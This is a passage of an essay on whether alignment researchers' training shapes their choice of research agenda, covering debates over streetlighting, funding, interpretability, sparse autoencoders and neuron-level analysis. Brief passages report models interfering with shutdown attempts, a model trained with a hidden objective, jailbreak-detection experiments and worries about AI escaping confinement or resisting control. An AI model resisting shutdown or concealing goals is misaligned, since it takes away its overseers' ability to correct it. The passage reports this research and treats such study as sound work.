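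When Gates brought up working on alignment, researchers wanted to know which projects were close to their current interests and skills. A computer-vision researcher who thinks this way might begin with the interpretability of image models because they would have the least to learn. Their training would then influence their choice of agenda from the start because of the effort of switching, even if they had a completely open mind.

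Gates also tested whether a researcher's subfield of AI predicted an interest in alignment, but called the results chaotic and warned readers not to trust them. Age made little difference. By contrast, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which uses a larger 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that people with five years' experience or less were more worried about AI than their seniors. Even if that finding is right, it could reflect a difference between generations, since researchers who started in 2018 learned about a different kind of AI from those who started in 1998.

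McLean's interviews are useful mainly for the reasons people gave. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, an interviewee, recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to come from something like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models. That mistake would be a kind of Einstellung that a whole field could share, with the latest impressive system as the familiar solution.

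However, two of the seven said that researchers should concentrate on language models even if human-level AI turns out to be something else, because nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet. In a ranking of agendas, these two would look the same as someone who had never thought about the alternatives. They may have preferred language models first and found the argument later, but they gave a reason that others can examine.

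Several interviewees complained that the field was insular, relied too heavily on theoretical arguments or lacked independent thought. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organisation, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. McLean's interviews are therefore much better evidence of what some researchers think of their colleagues' rigidity than of whether those colleagues are rigid.

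### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether training affects the choice of agenda, one would have to compare people with different training who entered alignment at about the same time and had the same mentor and employer. The time of entry matters because the most popular agendas and the available AI systems keep changing. Mentors often decide what newcomers work on, and a company may pay for some kinds of research and not others. If mathematicians and software engineers still chose different agendas, training would be a more plausible cause, although the tastes that led them to their degrees might also explain the difference.

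Following the same people over time would solve most of that problem. Researchers could rate the agendas before they joined one, then again each year, and say how they would respond to particular results. If mathematicians preferred theory from the start and their opinions then stayed the same, that would suggest selection. Entrenchment would be more likely if people who were open to other agendas at first responded less and less to the same kind of evidence. The study would also have to track people who left the field, or it would lose many of those who had changed their minds.

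There appears to be no published study of either kind. Arb Research's 2025 review comes with a public list of agendas and papers, which someone could combine with the CVs of each paper's authors to see which degrees go with which agendas. This would take little work and be worth doing, but it would cover only people who had published and would not show why they ended up working on those agendas.

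MATS is better placed to run such a study. According to MATS (2026), it has application data from five cohorts, mentors' ratings, alumni publications and an alumni survey, and it can link each person's records. Some applicants must have applied to both interpretability and control streams and got into only one. Comparing those who got into interpretability with those who got into control a few years later, adjusting for their scores, would give some idea of how working on an agenda affects people who were willing to do either.

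Even then, similar scores would not guarantee similar ability. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. MATS also finds that mainly engaged and successful alumni answer the alumni survey, so it probably misses anyone who became disillusioned and left.

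The study would also need many participants. If 50% of one group and 35% of another were still on their first agenda after three years, MATS would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three full cohorts in total, even if every fellow belonged to one group or the other and nobody dropped out.

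## What alignment researchers say about each other's training

Alignment researchers argue, mostly on LessWrong, about why their colleagues work on the wrong problems, and many of their theories involve training. People who have worked together for years notice things a survey would miss, but their essays and comments contain little systematic data, and nearly everyone involved has an agenda to defend.

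### Wentworth's case against the field

John Wentworth, who works on mathematical theories of agents, wrote in December 2024 that most of the field is streetlighting, meaning that it works on easy problems instead of the ones that matter. He takes this as given in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) and refers doubters to earlier essays, so he explains why researchers would make this mistake but doesn't show that they do.

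Selection is the largest part of the explanation. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a project. Alice tries "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob's results don't help with the hard part of alignment, but that is difficult to measure, while the results are easy to see.

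This process could change a field quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and that each year 60% of those on the hard problem and 20% of those on the easy one leave the field. After three years, about three people are left on the hard problem and 26 on the easy one, even though nobody has changed their mind about which matters more. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could still be the right ones.

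Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation: he thinks newcomers drift towards easy problems of their own accord. In his example, Carol, like Alice, is interested in latent knowledge. She realises that tampering with sensors could hide the very failures people need to see, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on sensors. Within seconds she has no idea where to begin and turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that future AI systems will deal with the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

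The closest thing to an experiment on this is a workshop in which people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* in one attempt. Wentworth reports, without giving figures, that participants very reliably introduced an assumption and then declared the level impossible without that assumption. This is a promising way to study the behaviour because game levels have known solutions and alignment problems don't.

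Carol's difficulty is almost the reverse of the Einstellung effect. The chess players missed the shorter mate because a familiar solution came to mind, whereas Carol turns away because no solution comes to mind. She is also a newcomer, so she has no expertise to keep her in an old approach.

Wentworth therefore wants to recruit people who would know where to begin. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to immediately see ways to approach them. He thinks recruits need roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and says that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, doesn't give comparable general skill. He doesn't care about the credential itself, and has only an undergraduate degree. He blames the shortage of such people on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible,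 because they mostly attract fairly typical science students.

When a commenter doubted that the hard parts of alignment require a physicist's kind of intelligence, Wentworth replied that he mainly meant physicists' knowledge of applied mathematics. People usually get started on a problem when it reminds them of something they have studied, and they try the tools that worked there. This is plausible, but chess players also recognised the smothered mate immediately, so a physicist who sees a way into an alignment problem within seconds may be responding only to the familiarity of a tool and not to whether it suits the problem.

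### How other researchers replied

One commenter doubted that people behave like Carol, arguing that researchers gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. The commenter thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. Another replied that five years earlier, people had openly said the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends.

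Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment theorist, suggested that flinching from a problem distorts other beliefs. Someone attached to the idea of confining an AI may come to doubt that AI could become capable enough to escape. Because of that doubt, they miss the flaws in other plans, such as releasing models in stages and recalling any that misbehave. This resembles Dane's idea that interrelated knowledge is hard to revise, but here the cause is attachment to a plan, which could affect someone in their first month of research.

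Other critics defended working on easier problems. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. A commenter noted that theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. The commenter argued that most theorists' views must therefore be wrong, and that a theorist who refuses to be distracted by easier work may spend years on an irrelevant problem. The commenter guessed that this kind of persistence had historically done as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to the leading agendas of 2018 that had since made little progress.

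This is the clearest accusation of entrenchment in the debate, and it is made against the people Wentworth admires. But slow progress doesn't prove that they are entrenched, and Wentworth would say that the hard problems are the ones to keep working on.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, compared Wentworth to the specialists in language and vision who dismissed neural networks. Those specialists insisted that the networks had only learned surface patterns and were making no progress towards real understanding, and many held this view long after it had become difficult to defend. Gao added that in most fields most work is poor, but a few people still do good work.

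Wentworth accepted that most work is poor, but said that in alignment the poor work is also what spreads. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. The exception matters because interpretability requires practical machine-learning skills. If his real objection to interpretability is that it will take too long, he and an interpretability researcher may disagree more about AI timelines than about how to do science.

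Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, disputed Wentworth's account of who enters the field. About 20% of the fellows in the previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants in the most recent round, behind personal recommendations, posts on X and several others. These figures cover only one programme, and people may have heard about alignment in a student club years before applying. Still, if student clubs aren't the main route into research, Wentworth needs another explanation for the shortage of people who see footholds.

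The same critical reviewer thought most of the essay amounted to someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that other researchers have different taste. A more favourable reviewer found the flinching model insightful but objected that people can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the central problem directly.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise the theory conference that Wentworth praises, responded with a parody. Its main character is a physicist-turned-alignment researcher who has to keep reminding himself that only physicists do real work. He could engage carefully with other people's research, but he chooses to dismiss it provocatively, which doesn't require understanding it. The parody shows how easily even a supporter of theoretical research can apply Wentworth's type of explanation to Wentworth himself.

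### The case against mathematicians

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2023. He described Christiano's work on "heuristic arguments", a mathematical way of explaining why a neural network behaves as it does, as an attempt to solve alignment with over-clever proofs. Aschenbrenner argued that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often guided by intuition and crude tricks, so he expected progress in alignment to come the same way. He was even more doubtful about abstract work on decision theory.

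Calling heuristic arguments proofs is a little unfair, because they are meant for cases where nobody can find a proof. Christiano had also led OpenAI's alignment team, so his experience went beyond mathematics. But Aschenbrenner's main point is about what has worked before, so it could be right no matter how flexible Christiano is.

Aschenbrenner also criticized some experimental research. He compared mechanistic interpretability to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics when someone is about to switch it on. He expected training on human feedback to fail once models become too capable for people to supervise. He preferred research that uses theory to pick a method that might work on more capable systems and then tests it on current ones. His example was a method for detecting, without relying on human judgements, whether a model is being honest. Collin Burns, who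 led that work, had discussed alignment with Aschenbrenner for years and helped with the essay. Researchers' opinions of an agenda may depend as much on whom they talk to as on what they studied.

One of Wentworth's critics cited a similar argument from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who pointed out in 2017 that engineers built telescopes, steam engines and aeroplanes before anyone had the theory to explain them. In a later discussion, someone used the steam engine to defend experimental alignment work, but another participant noted that James Watt's improved engine had relied on Joseph Black's research into heat. The history of technology has plenty of examples for both sides, so people can easily choose the ones that match their own way of working.

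Some of the sharpest criticism of MIRI's theoretical work came from a fellow theorist, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whom MIRI once supported. She still thinks that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad aims of agent foundations. But she says that MIRI was something of an echo chamber, gave too much weight to its founders' ideas and engaged too little with earlier research. She also accuses it of starting with a tool and then looking for uses for it. She adds that when MIRI gave up on its own programme, many people wrongly concluded that all similar work was doomed.

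Kosoy's complaint about nails is close to what entrenchment would look like from outside, but researchers choosing work they enjoy could look the same. One contributor, whose early work led to the result about programs that cooperate by proof, said that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems now in development and is "only" an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy. Someone who says this does the work because they like it, not because they have mistaken a familiar method for the best route to safe AI.

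Theorists can streetlight too, by choosing problems because they allow proofs. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before taking up agent foundations, points out that until recently almost all reinforcement learning theory dealt with "tabular" problems, in which a system keeps a separate entry for every situation. Real systems encounter far too many situations for that, but the simpler setting made theorems easier to prove.

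Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, tried in 2022 to use both ways of thinking. The engineering approach, as he called it, starts with problems that existing systems have, or that seem likely to get worse. The philosophical approach starts with much more advanced systems and relies on thought experiments, often with few technical details. Steinhardt observed that enthusiasts for one tend to dismiss the other as confused or irrelevant. He thought most machine-learning researchers underrated the philosophical approach, because larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways. But he argued that experimental findings also often remain true of later systems to a surprising extent.

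On this view, one person can use both approaches, so an engineer could list the problems an experiment suggests and then do a thought experiment before choosing a project. Training would still affect which approach came to mind first, but this would do less harm if the researcher reliably tried the other as well.

### Incentives, power and overconfidence

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, comes closest to blaming training. By an ontology he means the set of concepts people use to think about a subject. Many machine-learning researchers assumed that you give an AI a goal through a reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, so the idea of telling it what to do in ordinary language made little sense to them. The idea that a model might understand its own situation didn't fit their concepts either. Even researchers who accepted such an idea in principle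 struggled to work out what else it implied, partly because of what it would mean for their identity and career plans.

If Ngo is right about the concepts, this is entrenchment, whereas identity and career plans concern what researchers would lose by switching. Ngo also suspects that some of these researchers are looking for excuses to reject the alignment community's claims. He doesn't try to separate the three causes, which would be difficult to do from memory.

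Ngo gives the example of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who moved into alignment after starting to take models' awareness of their situation seriously. According to Ngo, Sutskever's later research on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones still relied on the concepts of machine learning and was unpromising from the start. Ngo recalls criticising it inside OpenAI at the time but doesn't remember whether he did so publicly, so outsiders can't easily count this as a successful prediction.

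Rif A. Saurous, a graduate student in Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, gave Ngo a more detailed account of experts overlooking a better method. The laboratory more or less explicitly rejected the idea that neural networks were the way forward. LeCun would visit and show impressive results, but when Saurous and his colleagues tried to reproduce them, they couldn't get their networks to train. They went back to methods that had better theory and were easier to train, two advantages that reinforced each other. They realized how wrong they had been about ten years later, after seeing faster hardware and other researchers' results.

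Saurous's story fits more than one explanation. The group's theory made neural networks look unattractive, which could be entrenchment. But the group did try them, and lacked a practical skill that LeCun couldn't easily pass on. Giving up on a method you can't get to work is often good judgement. The mistake was perhaps to treat their own failure as evidence against the method when someone else was visibly succeeding with it.

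Ngo's later essay, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), puts much more weight on motives. He argues that researchers who called their work alignment did much to make AI more capable. Because the future could go in many ways, a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which their project makes the world slightly safer. Some argued, for instance, that speeding up one part of AI development now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo says that people tended to apply this argument to whichever part they wanted to work on. One direct predecessor of ChatGPT was an OpenAI project to teach a language model to browse the web, which some researchers there justified by arguing that the model would be more honest if it could look things up.

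Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also discovered that he had once voted down an essay about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. These admissions make his account more credible, but they rest on memories he has reinterpreted since changing his mind.

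*What just happened?* describes one episode in which expertise did seem to hinder researchers. DeepMind's most senior scientists had strong ideas about which algorithms would lead to general intelligence, and the few people there who thought seriously about it expected a system to need some kind of body, if only in a simulated world. They therefore paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. DeepMind made a serious effort to build its own only after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said he had expected the team's method of training a chatbot to fail because it seemed too easy. But Irving also brought news that a rival was ahead, so DeepMind may have been responding to competition as well as to a better argument.

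Ngo also blames deference to prestigious institutions. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the field's most important funder, gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. One of its staff said that support for MIRI was modest partly because agent foundations had not won over many AI researchers. If those researchers disliked the work because it didn't resemble machine learning, Open Philanthropy would have spread their preference to the whole field without holding it itself.

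Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on decision theory and early digital currency, replied that Ngo was too generous to MIRI. Dai argued that people in general are bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was no exception, since it had planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agency before building anything. He also asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and a former employee's report that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI.

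Ngo complained that this was close to a general argument for doubting everything. Dai responded that his scepticism had led him to criticise MIRI's plans when most of LessWrong supported them, and to decide against investing in Anthropic when few others did. His explanation had at least influenced decisions before the outcome was known, unlike most of the others in this debate. It also counts against a purely commercial explanation, because MIRI had no product to sell and, if Dai is right, was still badly overconfident. But a weakness at strategy that everyone shares doesn't explain why one researcher chose interpretability and another chose theory.

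Another participant proposed a simpler explanation for what Ngo describes. Making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, so even sensible people who set out to do both might have ended up mostly doing the first.

### What each explanation predicts

It is easy to explain a colleague's choice of approach by their background after the fact. Critics can accuse a mathematician who works on theory of wanting everything to be a theorem, and accuse the same mathematician of avoiding the hard problem if they work on language models instead. Ngo's career doesn't fit easily with the view that training decides which approach a researcher takes. He was a research engineer, then studied philosophy, worked on forecasting and moved to AI governance. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, but took it up later despite having no strong background in mathematics.

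A correct explanation of why someone holds an opinion doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. Physicists might favour theory only because they studied physics, but theory might still be what alignment needs. An explanation is informative only if it rules something out in advance.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders and employers reward visible results | People leave hard problems sooner but still consider them important, and several years of guaranteed funding keeps more of them | Those who leave have decided that the problem doesn't matter |
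| Newcomers flinch from problems without footholds | Given a hard puzzle that has a solution, they soon switch to an easier version and call the original impossible | They work on the original for as long as they have |
| Physicists see footholds that others miss | On unfamiliar problems with known answers, their first ideas lead to solutions more often than those of equally able people | They have more ideas but no more success |
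| Mathematicians expect proofs | They still prefer a proof-based method after an experimental one has beaten it on a test they accepted beforehand | They change their minds as readily as engineers do |
| Machine-learning concepts hide important possibilities | Experienced machine-learning researchers forecast new models' behaviour worse than equally informed outsiders | They forecast it as well or better |
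| Researchers follow money, prestige and power | People with different degrees agree if they share an employer, and their opinions change soon after they move | Opinions follow degrees and survive a change of job |
| Everyone is overconfident | Forecasts about research are too confident whatever the forecaster's training or employer | Some groups are consistently well calibrated |

The tests of flinching and footholds would be fairly easy to run, because researchers could use puzzles or solved problems from other sciences. They would need to measure success rather than count a physicist's ideas, since having many ideas could reflect confidence alone. Employment records would be a weaker test of incentives, since people may leave an AI company because their opinions have already changed. Researchers would have to ask for those opinions well before anyone resigned.

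Agreeing on a prediction may be harder than testing it. One critic of Wentworth called agent foundations a castle in the clouds and said that alignment had become grounded only when researchers began experimenting on real models. A defender of theory asked for grounded predictions about superintelligent systems. After receiving some, the defender objected that they mostly concerned the structure of such a system, and that what mattered was whether it would seize resources or resist control. The two sides did find one prediction they could bet on, that a superintelligent system's behaviour would be a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. The defender expected that description to stop fitting once a system had reflected on and improved itself enough.

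A correct forecast may also lend less support to a research programme than its author hoped. Christiano had argued that researchers might build AGI with existing kinds of methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In *What just happened?*, Ngo accepts that events have supported this. He still rejects the research programme that Christiano built on it, because people might need to understand intelligence to make an AI safe, even if they can build one without that understanding.

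## Three cases in which AI researchers changed their methods

Language researchers, interpretability researchers and the theorists at MIRI each spent years on a method and then publicly moved away from it. Many explained why, so we can ask what each group knew, what evidence went against its method, how long it took to respond and what it did next. The answers are clearest for interpretability, where researchers compared their method directly with simpler ones.

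### Language researchers and large models

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that gets computers to work with human language. Its researchers used to build a separate system for each task, such as translating or answering questions, and many drew on linguistics to decide how a system should represent a sentence. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By 2020 a single transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3, could attempt many of these tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in late 2022.

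*When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) is an oral history based on interviews with 19 scientists. Ray Mooney, a computer scientist in Texas, had considered the new kind of model conceptually wrong and hadn't realised that it could do amazing things with enough training data. His expertise seems to have given him the reason to dismiss the model, as we would expect if he was entrenched. But Liam Dugan, then a graduate student, also dismissed the people who thought that scaling models up would lead to general intelligence. Evidently people could make this mistake without decades of experience, though a student may have picked up the opinion from older colleagues.

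Researchers adopted new tools faster than they changed their opinions. In late 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer that anyone could download and adapt, and within a year or two adapting it was a standard way to start an NLP project. The largest models later became too expensive for universities to train, and this switching cost kept some researchers who accepted the evidence from fully acting on it.

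Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviewees described a field that moves in cycles. A veteran who had seen several fashions pass therefore had some reason to expect the latest one to pass too. But the interviewees also described changes without historical parallel, including in the field's software and its use of benchmarks.

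In 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that more data would be enough, because nobody had shown that it would. That doubt was much harder to defend after GPT-3. Entrenchment is a plausible explanation for why someone like Mooney still held it over the next two years, but the evidence comes from people's memories of their earlier views, and most of them now know how things turned out.

### How superposition led to sparse autoencoders

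Early interpretability researchers tried to understand neural networks one neuron at a time. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. Researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In Inception v1, an image-recognition model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

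The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. Here is a small example with three concepts and two neurons:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the results and sets a negative total to zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the scores for A, B and C are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network detects both concepts at half strength. Superposition therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together, as with Korean text and web requests. All three concepts change the first neuron's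 activation, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would see a meaningless mixture.

Large networks have room for far more concepts than dimensions. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d.

If this is how networks work, researchers need to recover the directions before they can study anything else, and that is what a sparse autoencoder is for. It takes a network's activations, x, and computes a much longer list of numbers, f, called features. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

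(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the features' activations)

The second term discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to a single concept.

The first results were impressive. Anthropic turned 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and had a person rate samples of each from 0 to 14 for how understandable they were. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Other groups soon trained SAEs on much larger models. In 2024 Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for anyone to use.

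### DeepMind's negative results

Doubts about SAEs appeared within a year. Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that SAEs were very bad at rebuilding a model's activations. Replacing the activations at a single layer with the SAE's version made the model perform only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq suspected that many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the warning seemed true, but that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, and he guessed that they could be useful anyway.

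His team then tested whether they were. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect a user's harmful intent from a model's activations, even when the user disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

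The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The SAE version did the same with a small number of SAE features. The team expected the SAE version to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training examples.

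The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its own training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAEs were apparently discarding information the task required.

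DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research, citing these results and parallel work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a similar experience in another project, where researchers kept finding promising results for SAEs, but the advantage kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". More recently, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

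A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it can't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. SAEs might still help in that situation. In an exercise at Anthropic, they helped researchers discover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model, though searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

DeepMind made this decision 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and about eight months after the team had released its own large collection of SAEs. Severely entrenched researchers would be unlikely to have designed such a demanding test of their own method, published the failure and changed their plans. This looks like sound judgement. Switching was also fairly easy, because the team kept its jobs, models and most of its skills.

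### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced a larger change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would start from problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. For each problem they would choose a proxy task, try the simplest method first and use a more elaborate one only if that failed. They changed course partly because SAEs had disappointed them, but also because they thought that AI was advancing quickly and that newer models offered more safety-relevant behaviour to study.

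An earlier investigation by two members of the team is an example of this. Other researchers had found that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, which might have indicated a drive for self-preservation. The DeepMind researchers read the models' written reasoning and changed the prompts. The models seemed confused about whether finishing their task was more important than allowing the shutdown, and those tested stopped interfering when told clearly that shutdown came first. The researchers didn't need an SAE for this, and the case is close to the earlier example of an interpretability researcher who trains one when the model's reasoning already contains the explanation.

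Gao objected within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that the field had been making progress towards simple and faithful explanations of how networks work. He included the work of his own team, who train models with very few connections so that people can trace their computations. A real understanding of a network should also help with problems that nobody has thought to test for, whereas a proxy task can only be designed for a problem that someone has already identified.

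Proxy tasks may also favour methods that suit current models, such as reading their written reasoning. Wentworth might call the whole approach streetlighting. But DeepMind's team had spent years on the ambitious version and could say which results had disappointed it. It also didn't abandon SAEs completely, since DeepMind released a new collection of them the same month.

### Back to neurons

While DeepMind was moving away from reverse engineering, other researchers were returning to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how few units of a language model could do a simple grammatical task by themselves. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the most influential units and 40 other pairs for testing. They then replaced the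 activation of every unit outside the chosen set with its average and calculated:

faithfulness = (P_set − P_none) / (P_model − P_none)

P measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. P_model is its value for the whole model, P_set for the chosen units alone, and P_none for a model in which every unit is set to its average. If these were 5, 4.8 and 1, faithfulness would be (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95.

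SAEs had beaten neurons in earlier comparisons of this kind, but Arora and colleagues found that those comparisons had used a weak version of the neuron method. Each layer of the model first computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them to produce an output. Earlier researchers had analysed the mixed output. When Arora and colleagues analysed the activations instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units. SAEs still had a small lead, which disappeared when the team estimated each unit's influence with a better method. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect results.

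Analyzing neurons worked for subject-verb agreement, a very simple task, and also for a task with an intermediate step, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The model used small groups of neurons to get from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed its answer.

Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car information there for later use. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination. He also found that ordinary improvements to the model's design make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy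 to interpret, without changing its size or training data. According to Newsroom America (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have.

Estimates of how many neurons are understandable have varied widely. The earliest in the table below comes from *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, which describes a 2022 attempt to make neurons easier to understand by changing the network's design. The most recent comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap, who did their research in an Anthropic fellowship.

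| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic's SoLU* | Neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis | 35%, rising to 60% with the new design |
| Anthropic, 2023 | One person's rating of neurons in a one-layer model | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata's project at OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons that an automated method could explain, on the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
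| Cammarata, 2026 | Neurons with one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Networks can't have changed enough to explain a rise from 1.7% to 90%, so much of the difference must come from how researchers measured. Most older studies measured what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap also measured what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in their study looks polysemantic because it responds to questions about both password-cracking software and the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", as in the program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

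Cammarata's 90% figure is a preliminary estimate for one model, and he acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a reasonable extension of one concept, but a sceptic might count it as more than one.

Goodfire's technical companion study supports a more cautious version of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain activations in one language model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. The researchers also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But they acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

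A network can have readable parts and still be very hard to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep its rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token (a word or part of a word). Someone who had correctly labelled every one of those neurons would still have to explain how 286,000 of them work together.

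Other experts had doubts too. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

Nanda's reaction is consistent with his team's earlier standard, although it could look like stubbornness because he had already given up on full reverse engineering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searching for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's team had lost confidence in SAEs partly because SAEs had done poorly in a similar comparison,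 so it would be odd for the same people to embrace neurons as detectors. However, neurons need no training or labels, and Shone and Dunlap could use them to steer a model's behaviour about as well as with trained methods.

### Did sparse autoencoders keep researchers from checking neurons?

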